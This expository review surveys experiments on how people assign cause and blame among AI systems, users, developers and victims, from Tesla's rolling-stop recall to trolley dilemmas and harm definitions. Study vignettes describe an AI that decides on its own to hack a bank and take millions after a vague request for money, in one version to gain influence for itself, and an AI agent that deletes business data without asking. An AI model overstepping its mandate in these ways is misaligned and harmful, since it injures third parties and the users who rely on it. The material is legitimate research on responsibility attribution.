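### Custom and law at a stop sign

Many drivers slow down at stop signs without fully stopping, although the law requires a full stop. Makers of automated cars have to choose between this custom and the law. In October 2020 Tesla released software that let some cars using its "Full Self-Driving" feature roll through stop signs.

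*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), which Tesla submitted to the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, describes how this "rolling stop" worked. A car could travel at up to 5.6 miles per hour through a junction where every road has a stop sign. It did so only if the function was switched on, visibility was good, the speed limit on every approaching road was 30 miles per hour or less, and the car detected no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby; otherwise it stopped completely.

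Tesla met the regulator twice in January 2022 and then decided to recall 53,822 vehicles to disable a function that let them roll through stop signs. It knew of no collisions or injuries caused by the function. Rolling through a stop sign is illegal in most states, according to Motor Authority. The following year, according to Fortune (2023), Tesla recalled 362,758 vehicles with the same feature, and the regulator's examples of unsafe behaviour again included failing to come to a complete stop.

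The recall report describes the rolling stop both as a defect and as something Tesla had designed the cars to do, so the software had not malfunctioned in the ordinary sense. In its *Important Safety Recall* letter, Tesla told owners that it had "decided that a defect" existed. Unlike a person, a product that rolls through a stop sign can be called defective for breaking the rule, even if it does exactly what its developer intended. A developer who says that its AI agent "worked as designed" may therefore have shown only that the design was at fault.

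Suppose a car rolls through a stop sign and hits a cyclist riding without lights. The collision would not have happened if the car had stopped or the cyclist had been visible. The car did what drivers usually do, but it broke the law. In Roxborough and Cumby's version of the pen story, the rule mattered more than the custom, so people would probably still see the car as a cause. The cyclist's violation should lower the car's causal rating somewhat.

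Now suppose the car stops completely at an empty junction, and a driver who is following too closely hits it from behind because he expected it to roll through. The car obeyed the law and the driver did not keep a safe distance, so people should mainly name the driver as the cause. The full stop might still make the car seem more of a cause if people think of it as unusual.

Whether people find an automated car's full stop at an empty junction unusual may depend on which cars they compare it with. Such a stop may be unusual for human drivers but normal for automated cars, and the driver behind can take this into account only if he knows the car is automated. As automated cars become more common, a full stop may come to seem ordinary for any car. These predictions rest on a story about professors and pens, and people may care more about custom on the road, where safety depends on anticipating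 what others will do.

### When using AI becomes normal

The spread of AI also changes what people expect of those who use it. Tobia and colleagues studied this in March 2020 with a nationally representative sample of US adults, analysing 1,356 responses. In their scenario, a hospital routinely uses an AI system that recommends doses for a patient with ovarian cancer. The system recommends either the standard 900 mg or an unusual 4,500 mg, and the doctor accepts or rejects the advice. In every version, the treatment harms the patient. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

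When the AI system recommended the standard dose, doctors who followed the advice received an average rating of 5.77, and those who gave an unusual dose instead averaged 3.87. When it recommended an unusual dose, doctors who followed the advice averaged 5.09, and those who gave the standard dose instead averaged 4.55. In this scenario, following the system's advice therefore raised ratings more (by 1.22 points on average) than keeping to standard care did (0.68 points).

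Tobia and colleagues predicted that the incentive to accept AI advice would grow as AI use became more common, because what people consider reasonable depends partly on what they think is common. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 with 1,202 US adults and 1,358 German adults (*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, 2026). They also surveyed 248 German doctors in 2023 and 2024. The table gives the average effect of each factor, calculated from the mean ratings in the two papers.

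| Participants | Points added by following the AI system | Points added by giving the standard dose |
|---|---|---|
| US adults, 2020 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| US adults, 2023 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| German adults, 2023 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| German doctors, 2023–24 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

Tacconelli and colleagues emphasise that the pattern among US adults was the same as before. But the advantage of following the AI system was about a third as large as it had been, the opposite of what Tobia and colleagues had predicted. The advantage of giving the standard dose also shrank, so changing attitudes to AI probably don't explain the whole decline. The later study used a different participant panel and worded the question differently, which may account for some of the change.

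The scenario may also be a poor test of the prediction. It describes the system as routine in both years, so participants didn't have to rely on their own sense of how common medical AI was. A better test would vary how many hospitals in the story use the system.

Kornowicz and colleagues varied which source of advice was normal in a workplace. They asked 245 people in the United Kingdom to imagine being a new employee at a consulting firm who has to write a market analysis. The employee notices that colleagues, or a manager, usually consult either a senior analyst or an AI tool. The employee then does the same or the opposite, and the client complains about the report. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how much they would regret the decision.

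Going against the norm raised regret by 0.25 points on average, while using the AI tool raised it by 0.89. When consulting the analyst was normal, participants whose character used the AI tool reported 1.14 points more regret than those whose character asked the analyst. When using AI was normal, the gap was about 0.62 points, so this norm weakened the aversion to using AI but did not remove it. Whether the employee had observed colleagues or a manager made no significant difference.

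Breaking the norm increased regret modestly on average, but mostly among participants whose character used AI. For them, regret was about 0.46 points higher when the character was the only person to use AI than when everyone else used it too. When the character asked the analyst instead, regret differed by only 0.06 points depending on whether everyone else did the same.

Regret about one's own imagined decision differs from blame or a causal judgment about someone else. Kornowicz and colleagues also note that Bogard and Shu (2022), whose experiments inspired theirs, found a stronger effect of norms, and even a preference for algorithms when using them was normal. But if the asymmetry holds for other people's decisions, then as AI agents spread, an engineer who delegates a task to one would seem less of a cause of a failure well before doing the work by hand seemed unusual.

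Medicine appears to be at a similar stage. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review published in October 2026, describes using medical AI as not yet customary and failing to use it as not yet negligent. A doctor who never consults an AI system therefore still follows custom. In Tobia and colleagues' scenario, by contrast, consulting one was routine, and people judged doctors more harshly for rejecting its advice.

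## How people divide blame between an AI agent and the humans around it

Researchers have begun to test how people divide blame and causal responsibility when an AI system and one or more humans contribute to the same harm. Most ask participants to rate each party separately, so participants can blame everyone heavily or nobody at all. Some also vary who made a mistake or broke a rule, which brings them closer than earlier work to testing the norm effect on AI.

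### One mistake or two

Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) asked people about cars with a main driver, who steers, and a standby driver, who is supposed to step in if the main driver makes a mistake. Either driver can be a human or a machine. In every story, the car kills a pedestrian. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how blameworthy each driver was and how far each had caused the death, and the researchers analysed the two ratings together.

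In one type of story, the main driver is on a safe course and the standby driver swerves into the pedestrian. In the first study, with 786 participants, making this mistake raised a driver's rating by 64 points. Whether the driver was human or machine made no reliable difference. Awad and Levine connect this to research on norms and causal judgment, and suggest that a mistake counts as a norm violation.

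The result is weaker evidence for the norm effect than it looks. The norm effect concerns outcomes that needed both factors, but the main driver's safe course did nothing to bring about this death, so the main driver would probably have received a low rating even without a norm effect. The driver who made the mistake was also always the last to act.

In the other type of story, the main driver is heading for the pedestrian and the standby driver fails to swerve. Either driver could have prevented the death, so it required both mistakes. Human drivers received ratings 17 points higher than machines in these stories. A machine also received a lower rating when it shared the car with a human. As main driver, it averaged 57.2 with a human on standby and 68 with a second machine on standby, although it behaved identically in both cases. As standby driver, it averaged 53.4 when the main driver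 was human and 68 when the main driver was a machine.

The machine's rating was lower than the human's. If people expected machines never to make mistakes, the machine's mistake should have seemed more abnormal and its rating should have been higher. Two later studies presented the crash as a realistic newspaper article and found the same pattern, but the gap between human and machine was 10.7 points in one and only 2.6 in the other. The smaller gap comes from a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans, so the general public may favour the machine only slightly.

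In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025) studied humans and machines that act independently, with neither supervising the other. Their three studies had 628 participants and used stories about driving, medicine and military decisions. In the first two, people blamed a party that broke a norm more than one that followed it, and the size of this effect did not differ between humans and machines. In the third, people who blamed one party more blamed the other less, whichever was the machine. Kominsky and colleagues had found something similar for causal ratings, where one person's breach of a rule made another person seem less of a cause.

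These are the most direct tests so far of whether breaking a norm counts against a machine as it does against a person, and they found that it does. But the findings are about blame, and people could blame a machine for breaking a norm without seeing it as any more of a cause. Failing to find a difference between humans and machines also doesn't show that there is none, because a study with a few hundred participants could easily miss a gap as small as 2.6 points.

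Supervision may explain why the two sets of results differ. In the shared cars, one driver has a duty to correct the other, and people may think a human is more obliged to make up for a machine's failures than the reverse. When the human and the machine act independently, neither has that duty.

### An AI that robs a bank

The machines in those stories mostly steer cars or make a single decision. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) used a story in which the AI is closer to a present-day agent. A man asks a widely used AI system to "generate money quickly", without suggesting a crime. The AI considers various options, decides hacking is best, and takes millions of dollars from accounts at a bank.

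In the first of five studies, fifty people rated Brown and the AI on causation and blame, each from 0 to 100. The AI's causal rating averaged 80.4 and Brown's 42.2. The AI also received more blame, 78.4 compared with 45.0.

This result fits the norm effect, since the AI committed a crime and Brown made a harmless request. But the AI also chose the method, intended the theft and was the last to act, and any of these could have raised its rating. Participants also thought the theft would have been more likely to happen without Brown than without the AI, so they may have believed the AI made more of a difference. The study had no version in which the AI did something equally decisive without breaking a rule.

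When participants explained their ratings, 18 per cent of the explanations mentioned a broken norm, 26 per cent mentioned intention or foresight, and 20 per cent mentioned autonomy. This is only weak evidence that norms were not the main influence, because people often can't tell what influenced their own judgments.

The second study, with about 160 participants, varied how much the AI decided for itself. In one version, Brown orders it to break into the accounts. Another version repeats the original story. In the last version, Brown only mentions that he has political plans and wants to fund a campaign, and the AI concludes that money would increase its own influence. The third study, with 160 new participants, swapped the roles, so that the AI gives the instruction and Brown does the hacking.

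| What happens | Brown's causal rating | AI's causal rating |
|---|---|---|
| Brown orders the AI to hack the bank, and it does | 82.0 | 62.2 |
| Brown asks the AI for money, and it decides to hack | 50.9 | 79.5 |
| Brown mentions his plans, and the AI decides to seek money and hack | 48.0 | 78.1 |
| The AI orders Brown to hack the bank, and he does | 84.4 | 56.3 |
| The AI tells Brown to make money, and he decides to hack | 92.7 | 27.4 |

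Carro and Lagnado attribute the result in the first row to the AI's lack of autonomy. They cite Cheung and colleagues (2024), who found that when one person tells another to do something wrong, people generally see the one who does it as the main cause. Here participants instead chose the person who gave the order as the main cause, perhaps because an AI seems less free to refuse than a human accomplice.

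However, the first two rows differ in more than autonomy. Brown breaks a norm when he orders the crime, but not when he makes a harmless request. Under Icard and colleagues' formula, with the same invented values as in the database case, the AI scores 0.98 and Brown 0.28 when only the AI does wrong, and both score 0.91 when Brown orders the crime. The formula therefore accounts for a large rise in Brown's rating and a small fall in the AI's without reference to autonomy. It can't account for the AI ending up 20 points below him, so that gap is the better evidence that people treat an AI under orders as something like a tool.

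Giving the AI still more freedom made no significant difference. In the third row, Brown asked the AI for nothing, yet people blamed him about as much (49.4) as when he had asked it for money (49.7). They may have thought that anyone whose conversation sets off a disaster shares some of the blame. Or they may have been unsure how much to blame him and chose a rating near the middle of the scale.

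Swapping the roles allows a comparison between a human and an AI doing the same thing. In each of the four comparable positions, the human's causal rating was 13 to 26 points higher than the AI's, and the difference in blame was 20 to 40 points. When only one party broke the law, that party got the higher causal rating, by 65 points if it was Brown and by 29 if it was the AI.

This is hard to reconcile with Meier and colleagues' finding that a violation counts equally against humans and machines. One possible reason is that Brown could easily have ignored a chatbot's suggestion, whereas an AI exists to carry out its user's requests. Another is that robbing a bank is plainly deliberate, and people may care more about a human's intentions than a machine's. In a study of car crashes by Stojilović and colleagues, learning that a crash was intentional raised blame by about 12 points for a taxi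 driver and 6 for a self-driving car.

### Adding the developer and taking the AI apart

A developer is further from the theft than Brown or the AI. If people mainly blamed whoever acted last, they should have largely ignored the developer. Carro and Lagnado tested this prediction in their fourth study, which analysed responses from 159 people.

In one version, Brown orders the hack. The developer had learned during testing that the AI could suggest ways to attack banks, but released it anyway to stay ahead of competitors. Causal ratings averaged 85.7 for Brown, 77.9 for the developer and 54.3 for the AI. But participants thought the developer was better able to foresee the theft (80.8) than Brown was (71.3).

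In the other version, Brown asks for money and the AI decides to hack the bank. The developer has not done enough security testing to meet technical standards. The average causal rating was 81.8 for the developer, 73.3 for the AI and 38.1 for Brown. The difference between the developer and the AI was not statistically significant, but the developer received significantly more blame (82.2 compared with 68.5).

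So people don't simply pick the party closest to the harm. The developer's high ratings fit the norm effect, since the developer broke a professional standard. But without a version in which the developer tests the system properly, we can't tell how much of this came from the poor testing and how much from being the developer.

In the story, Brown also fell short of the developer's expectation that users supervise the AI continuously, because he went out to buy groceries while it worked. Carro and Lagnado nevertheless treat him as having broken no norm, and his low ratings suggest that participants did not hold the shopping trip against him much. A developer's rule for its users may carry less weight than a legal or professional rule, especially when few people would think of obeying it.

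Carro and Lagnado also conclude that introducing the developer reduces the user's causal role but not the AI's. The evidence for this is weak. Brown's rating fell significantly, from 50.9 in the second study to 38.1 in the fourth, while the AI's fell from 79.5 to 73.3, which was not significant. But the two falls did not differ significantly from each other, so the data don't establish that the developer drew causal responsibility away from Brown in particular. The second study's story also mentioned Brown's political campaign, which the fourth left out. In the first study, which left it out too, his rating was 42.2, only about four points higher than when the developer was present.

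The fifth study, with about 160 participants, presented the AI as a language model that plans the steps and an "agentic tool" that carries them out. When the AI chose to hack the bank, participants rated the tool as more of a cause (78.4) than the language model (68.7). This matches what Cheung and colleagues found with two humans, where people saw the one who acted as more of a cause than the one who gave directions.

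Brown's rating changed more, dropping to 25.0, well below his rating in either of the earlier studies that told the same story about a single AI. The tool's rating was almost the same as the whole AI's had been. Describing the machinery between a request and its result may make the requester seem more remote from the result. When Brown ordered the hack, the same description made little difference to his rating, which averaged 88.7.

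Public accounts of real incidents, such as the PocketOS deletion, often describe such machinery. If the bank result carries over, people who read a detailed account rather than only a headline would see the person who assigned the task as less of a cause.

### How expected a decision was

None of these experiments measures how abnormal an action seemed. In *Towards a computational model of responsibility judgments in sequential human-AI collaboration*, Tsirtsis, Gomez-Rodriguez and Gerstenberg (2024) built a small simulated world in which they could calculate this for a human's decisions. Fifty participants watched 16 animated car trips in which Jane and an AI share the driving and fail to reach her workplace on time. Jane knows which roads are closed, the AI knows where traffic is heavy, and neither knows about accidents. At some point the AI asks Jane who should drive the rest of the way,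 and she decides. Participants then rated how responsible Jane and the AI each were for the delay, from 0 to 100.

The model of Jane's responsibility uses two quantities. Let X be how likely she was, given what she knew, to make the opposite decision. Let G be the chance that the opposite decision would have got them there in time. Then:

Jane's responsibility = a + bX + cG + dXG

The researchers estimated the weights a to d from the ratings. X is high if Jane keeps the wheel when she has good reason to think the AI would do better, because almost anyone in her position would have handed over control. If the AI would have arrived on time, G is also high. The last term allows X and G to reinforce each other.

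The model's predictions correlated with the average ratings of Jane at 0.83, compared with 0.38 for a simpler model based only on how long she had driven. Most of the model's accuracy came from X, which alone predicted the ratings far better than G alone. In pairs of trips that differed only in whether the opposite decision would have succeeded, Jane's rating was only about 6 points higher when it would have, and that difference was uncertain.

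The results suggest that people hold a human more responsible for a surprising decision, but they don't show whether this is because the decision departs from a statistical norm or from a standard of good judgment. In the model, Jane tends to choose whatever she believes is more likely to succeed, so her surprising decisions are also her unwise ones. Participants also reasoned in different ways, and for 21 of the 50, the time Jane had spent driving best predicted their ratings of her.

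For the AI, the results were reversed. The time it had spent driving correlated with its average ratings at 0.96, while the proposed model's predictions correlated at only 0.64. However, the model's equation for the AI does not include how expected its behaviour was. It uses the chance that Jane would have arrived on time without any help, plus an amount that grows as her own responsibility shrinks. The experiment therefore did not test whether surprising behaviour by the AI would have made it seem more responsible, so the results do not establish that people judge humans by their decisions and machines by how much they did.

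It would have been a difficult test in any case. Only Jane decided who should drive, and the AI followed sensible routes given what it knew, so it rarely did anything surprising. Ratings of the AI varied little from trip to trip.

The AI's equation probably also fitted badly because, in it, more responsibility for Jane meant less for the AI. But the AI's average rating was the same whether Jane's decision was good or bad, and only hers changed. Meier and colleagues found that blame for one party did reduce blame for the other, but their machines acted independently, while this one was an assistant that did what Jane allowed. Still, Longin and colleagues (2023), whose work Tsirtsis and colleagues cite, reported that people hold even smart AI assistants responsible.

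### Whether anyone is left to answer for the harm

Some philosophers think AI systems will cause harm for which no human deserves blame, which they call a responsibility gap. *In the loop, out of sync* (2026), a conference paper, gives the example of a hospital AI that wrongly assigns low priority to an incoming patient, who then dies. Defenders of the idea, including Matthias (2004) and Sparrow (2007), argue that nobody can predict what a learning system will do, and that it is unjust to blame people for what they could not predict. Critics such as Köhler and colleagues reply that the familiar standards of negligence and recklessness cover the vast majority of these cases. For example, a hospital might be reckless to rely on a system it knows is unpredictable. Both sides accept that whether anyone deserves blame depends largely on how much control people keep over the system.

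Surveys can show whether people think there is nobody to blame, but not who deserves blame. If the public always finds a human culprit, a real gap in responsibility could go unnoticed, and someone might be blamed unfairly.

Participants held the developer responsible even when the AI had chosen to commit the crime, which Carro and Lagnado say runs counter to the responsibility gap. But that developer had neglected its security testing, and someone who believes in responsibility gaps can agree that a negligent developer is to blame. The difficult case is one in which the developer tested the system thoroughly, the user asked for something reasonable, and the AI did harm anyway.

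In a crash study by Stojilović and colleagues, 2,647 participants read about a collision at a busy intersection. Either a human-driven taxi or a self-driving car collided with another car, and the other car's driver was hurt. The story mentioned no wrongdoing by the company behind the taxi or the self-driving car. Yet blame for the company averaged 68.4 when the car drove itself and 34.8 when a human drove. When a machine is involved, people seem to look for an organisation to hold responsible, even without evidence of negligence.

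People did not blame the self-driving car any less than the taxi driver. When the story left the cause of the crash unclear, they blamed the car slightly more (64.0 versus 59.8). The difference vanished after they learned five further facts, such as whether the driver or car could have foreseen the crash or had tried to prevent it. The researchers assigned these facts at random, so on average they were equally damning for the car and the driver. The early difference may have come from people's assumptions about self-driving cars, since they had little else to go on. People often first hear about real accidents with similarly little information.

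Foreseeing the crash increased blame for both human drivers and self-driving cars. Trying to prevent it reduced blame, particularly when the driver or car was capable of preventing it. An operator whose AI agent has caused damage might therefore reduce the blame by showing that the agent tried to prevent the damage, although the study did not test whether this would reduce blame for the company as well as the car.

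Some evidence suggests that blaming an AI can excuse a human. According to Carro and Lagnado, Joo (2024) found that people who see more of a mind in an AI blame it more and hold the human involved less accountable. A human could then benefit from presenting an AI agent as an independent colleague. But *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found at most a weak relationship between how humanlike people consider AI and how much fault they assign to it. This may be because the researchers asked participants about the AI systems they use every day rather than the ones in the study's stories.

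### The nearest human

The opposite worry is that too much blame falls on a human who happened to be close by. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish describes human operators who are blamed for an automated system's failure although they had little control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. The operator similarly shields the system and the company that built it from most of the blame.

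The first fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016, shows how people might blame the driver when both the driver and the software fail. Awad and Levine recount that neither noticed a white trailer against a bright sky, so neither braked. The press concentrated on the driver, and a rumour spread that he had been watching a Harry Potter film, though investigators found no evidence for it.

The higher ratings for humans in the two-mistake stories point in the same direction. But the human in those stories could have swerved and saved the pedestrian, so the ratings don't show that people were unfair. The bank studies also found the reverse, with Brown rated much lower than the AI when the AI chose to commit the crime. People may judge standby drivers more strictly than someone who delegates a task and goes shopping, because a standby driver's only job is to catch mistakes. An engineer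 whose role is to approve a coding agent's commands is more like a standby driver than like Brown.

The crumple-zone worry is most serious when the human could not realistically have prevented the harm. The first experiment in *In the loop, out of sync*, with 260 participants, varied how much control a nurse had over the hospital AI's decisions. The nurse either had to authorise each decision, could intervene when necessary, or had no further control once the system was running. Participants held the nurse about equally responsible in the first two versions. They rated the nurse very differently in the third, presumably because they saw that the nurse could do nothing. The AI's rating was the same in all three.

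People therefore don't blame a human merely for being nearby. But they blamed a nurse who approves every decision and one who only watches for trouble about equally. In a busy hospital, the nurse who only watches might be far less likely to notice one wrong classification among hundreds. The same applies to a user who lets an AI agent run by itself and occasionally glances at its activity. If the agent deletes something important, others may judge that user as though they had approved the deletion.

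A second experiment, with 520 participants, varied the design of the system. In some versions it responded to the considerations the hospital staff thought decisive, and its behaviour could be traced to someone who understood its abilities and limits. In others it met neither condition. The poor design increased the responsibility people assigned to the hospital's IT staff and board, but had no significant effect on their ratings of the nurse. This supports the crumple-zone worry more directly than the car studies do.

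Nguyen and colleagues asked what happens to an AI's share of the blame when the AI cannot bear it. They recruited 199 Americans to act as jurors, and each judged two of four stories. In one story, which resembles the database case, an AI system deletes important business data from a shared server without asking anyone. The victim managed the server and had ignored two emails recommending backups and labels.

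Participants divided 100 per cent of the fault between the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the AI's user and the AI itself. Just over a third gave the AI some fault in at least one story. One of them gave it 65 per cent of the fault for the lost data because it had acted "without checking with anyone first". Another gave it 35 per cent but added that the AI could delete files only if the company's settings allowed it. The researchers then explained that an AI system is not a legal person and can't be at fault in law, and asked everyone to divide the fault again.

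Three participants first gave identical answers to a story about a leaked manuscript, and their second answers show how people can treat the AI's share of the blame.

| Allocation | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three at first | 10 | 40 | 35 | 15 |
| First participant's revision | 10 | 55 | 35 | – |
| Second participant's revision | 12 | 47 | 41 | – |
| Third participant's revision | 25 | 30 | 45 | – |

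When the AI was removed, the first participant transferred its whole share of the blame to the company that had deployed it. The second increased everyone else's share in proportion. The third more than doubled the victim's share and reduced the company's, as if the company were less to blame without the AI.

Nguyen and colleagues call it "blame leakage" when the AI's share goes to the victim or the user. How often it happened depends on the baseline. If the company should inherit the AI's whole share, blame leaked in 73 per cent of the allocations that had given the AI some fault. That figure includes people who, like the second participant, only scaled up their earlier answers. If proportional scaling is the baseline, blame leaked in 27 per cent. Some of those people may simply have changed their minds, which can't be ruled out because no group repeated the task with the AI still on the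 list.

Even the lower figure is evidence against assuming that blame for an AI system will naturally pass to the company that deployed it. This figure matters more when the user is also the victim, as in the database case. The booking company gave the agent its task and also lost the data, so any blame that shifted away from the agent would fall on the business it had harmed.

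## Action, refusal and default behaviours

An AI agent can contribute to a loss by acting, as when it deletes a database, or by not acting, as when it refuses a request, waits for permission or leaves a fault alone because nobody mentioned it. To say that doing nothing caused a loss, people need a baseline, a state or action to compare with what happened. Without one, the claim would be true of almost everybody, because there are always countless helpful things that each of us is not doing.

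### The gardener and the stranger

A family pays a gardener to water their plants while they are away. He doesn't, and the plants die. They would have lived if either the gardener or a stranger from across town had watered them, so both failures pass the but-for test. Yet people would normally blame the gardener's failure and not mention the stranger's. Clarke, Shepherd and colleagues (2015), in *Causation, Norms, and Omissions*, quote a similar case from the philosopher Sarah McGrath. Barry promises to water Alice's plant but doesn't, and Carlos, who lives in Australia and has never heard of Alice, doesn't water it either.

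The gardener was supposed to water the plants, and compared with that, his failure made things worse. Nobody expected the stranger to do anything, so the natural baseline for him is an ordinary day at home, which is what he had. On the counterfactual account, people imagine the gardener watering the plants, but not the stranger.

Clarke and colleagues tested whether norms matter more for omissions than for actions. In their first experiment, with 587 participants, two cars collide at a junction where Greta has a green light and Rachel, who isn't paying attention, has a red one. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether one driver's conduct was "one of the causes", wording that allows both drivers to be causes. Rachel averaged 5.96 and Greta 3.30. Whether the statement mentioned an action ("driving into the intersection") or an omission ("not stopping") made no significant difference.

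Those phrases describe the same behaviour, so the researchers ran a second experiment in which Rachel either turned left through the red light or failed to brake. Her rating was almost the same for turning (6.08) as for failing to brake (5.98). In a third experiment, a faulty light showed green to both drivers, so neither was breaking the law. Participants still did not rate Rachel's driving on and her not stopping significantly differently, and they agreed much more strongly that the faulty light was a cause. If these results carry over to AI agents, people could see an agent whose job is to back up a database as very much a cause of its loss, even if the agent never touched it.

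### Why actions usually seem more causal

Other researchers have found an action effect, in which people tend to judge actions as more causal than inactions with the same result. *A counterfactual explanation for the action effect in causal judgment* (Henne, Niemi and colleagues, 2019) describes a man, Ned, whose motorboat starts only if the motor is in the lock position. He either moves it there or finds it there already and leaves it. Across three such stories, with 806 participants, agreement that the outcome happened because of what the person did averaged 6.25 when the person acted and 5.75 when they left things alone.

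Clarke and colleagues may have missed a difference of this size. Their second experiment had only about 50 people per version, and their larger first experiment compared two descriptions of the same behaviour. The drivers also had obligations, whereas Ned was free to leave his motor as it was.

One explanation for the action effect is that an action transfers force to its result and an inaction doesn't. Henne and colleagues propose instead that people more readily imagine someone not acting than an idle person doing something. To compare these explanations, they rewrote the stories so that either of two conditions was enough to produce the outcome. Ned's boat, for example, would now also start if the gear was in neutral, which it was. His action transfers as much force as before, so if force explained the effect, actions should still have been rated higher than inactions. Instead, actions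 averaged 2.72 and inactions 4.11. Another experiment, with 1,695 people and new stories, produced both the action effect and its reversal.

Icard and colleagues' formula gives the same pattern if not acting has a higher normality value than acting. The evidence about what people imagine is weaker. In a follow-up, Henne and colleagues asked participants how relevant the alternatives were, and the answers did not depend on whether the person had acted. People may favour some alternatives without being able to report it, but the follow-up does not directly support that.

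The action effect was about half a point, whereas breaking a rule added more than two points in Icard and colleagues' joint-cause stories. The comparison is rough because the stories were different, but it suggests that an AI agent with a duty to act would not be judged much more favourably for doing nothing.

### When a machine does not intervene

Research on machines that fail to act has mostly used a variant of the trolley problem. A train carrying four miners has lost its brakes and will hit a wall. A repairman or a repair robot can switch it to a side track, which would save the four but kill a miner working there. *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?* (Malle, Scheutz and colleagues, 2015) asked 316 people about such a case. They blamed the human more for switching the train than for letting it run on, but did not blame the robot more for switching. Some later papers describe the robot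 result as more blame for not intervening, and others as nearly equal blame for the two decisions.

Malle, Scheutz and their colleagues repeated the comparison in three studies in *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, adding drawings of the repairman or machine. The robot in these drawings looks mechanical. Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz (2021) ran two more studies in *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, one in Japan and one in both Japan and the United States. The table gives average blame, with higher numbers meaning more blame.

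| Study | Human acts | Human does not act | Robot acts | Robot does not act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malle and Scheutz, first study | 47.9 | 27.8 | 24.0 | 31.4 |
| Malle and Scheutz, third study, text only | 53.0 | 22.3 | 26.4 | 26.4 |
| Malle and Scheutz, third study, with pictures | 49.9 | 32.2 | 33.6 | 38.7 |
| Komatsu and colleagues, Japan | 38.3 | 22.0 | 36.3 | 30.4 |
| Komatsu and colleagues, Japan and US | 41.2 | 14.3 | 42.4 | 23.7 |

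In every row, acting adds more blame for the human than for the robot, but the reason varies. In Malle and Scheutz's first study, the robot received about 24 points less blame than the human for acting and only 4 points more for not acting. In Komatsu and colleagues' second experiment, people blamed the two equally for acting, but blamed the robot 9 points more for not acting. The first result suggests that people forgive a robot for making the sacrifice, and the second suggests that they expect a robot to make it. But in both of Komatsu and colleagues' experiments, the robot still received more blame for acting than for doing nothing.

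The effect is also inconsistent. Malle and Scheutz's second study, the largest of their three with 941 participants, did not reproduce it, and people blamed every kind of agent more for acting. In the first study, it appeared only when the action was described neutrally as switching the train, not when it was described as directing the train towards the single miner. Komatsu and colleagues' American sample alone showed no significant effect. They cite a series of studies with over 3,000 Americans that found a small average effect of 0.25 standard deviations.

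Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas*, found no such interaction. They told 195 students about either a railway worker or an "artificial intelligence program" facing the trolley problem. The students blamed the AI more than the worker (43.97 compared with 31.63), whichever choice the agent made. Another 194 students read about pushing someone off a footbridge to stop the trolley. They blamed pushing more than not pushing, whether the agent was a human or an AI. A study with 195 participants would miss an interaction of 0.25 standard deviations more often than detect it, so these results are weak evidence against an interaction.

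The most informative result for software agents may come from Malle and Scheutz, who included a stationary machine described in the text as an "Artificial Intelligence". People blamed it more for acting than for standing by, much as they blamed a human or a humanoid robot. Malle and Scheutz could not explain this result, but they suspect that people had no clear idea of what an AI was and fell back on a general sense of right and wrong. Most people now have some experience of AI, so the pattern may have changed, but these studies give no good reason to expect people to blame an AI agent more for refusing than for acting.

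A dilemma about sacrificing one person to save four is also an unusual test. *Innocence over utilitarianism* instead reports eight experiments, with 3,752 participants, on a rescue in which doing nothing was not an option. People judged a robot more favourably for saving one innocent victim than for saving two people who had caused the accident. This result casts doubt on the idea that people simply want machines to save as many lives as possible.

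Sometimes the expected behaviour is to act. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* describes a study in which launching a drone strike endangers a child and cancelling it risks a terrorist attack. People held a human pilot far more responsible for cancelling than for launching, but blamed artificial agents about equally for either. Pilots are presumably expected to carry out their missions, so cancelling may have looked like the departure. Stopping could look like a departure for an AI agent too, if it is halfway through a task that its user expects it to finish.

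### Failing to help, or doing harm

Computer scientists who want to define harm precisely, so that a machine can avoid it, have the same problem as the gardener's employers. Someone can be worse off than they might have been without anyone having harmed them. A definition therefore needs a baseline, and two definitions from 2022 set it differently.

In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson compare an action with a default action. Let U be how good the outcome was for the person, and U* how good it would have been under the default action. Then:

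harm = the average of max(0, U* − U)

The average covers the ways the default action might have turned out, given what actually happened. In any case where the person would have done no better under the default action, the difference counts as zero, so a gain in one case cannot cancel a loss in another.

In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern compare outcomes with a default level of wellbeing, called the default utility. Roughly, an action harms someone if it causes an outcome that is below this level and worse than the outcome of some alternative action. They also use a fuller account of causation than the but-for test, so Assassin can harm the victim by poisoning the drink even though Backup was standing by. Under Richens and colleagues' basic formula, the harm is zero if Assassin's default action is to do nothing, because Backup would have killed the victim anyway.

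Suppose an AI agent is tidying a booking company's test files when it finds that the disk holding the live database is about to fail. It finishes tidying and does nothing about the disk, which fails that night. The company's position scores 100 if the data survives and 0 if it is lost, and copying the database would certainly have saved it.

If the default action is to carry on with the assigned task, U* and U are both 0, so the agent failed to help but did no harm. If the default action is to copy any database in danger, U* is 100 and the agent did 100 points of harm. The choice of default utility also determines whether the agent did harm. If the default utility is 0, because the company was not entitled to a rescue, the outcome is not below it and there was no harm. If it is 100, the agent harmed the company, because the outcome is below the default and copying the database would have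 led to a better one.

Now suppose the agent copied half the records, leaving the company at 50. It rescued half the data compared with doing nothing, but did 50 points of harm compared with copying everything. Which description is right depends on what the agent was supposed to do, as it did for the gardener. Further facts about the disk or the agent would not settle the question, and the definitions take the answer as an input.

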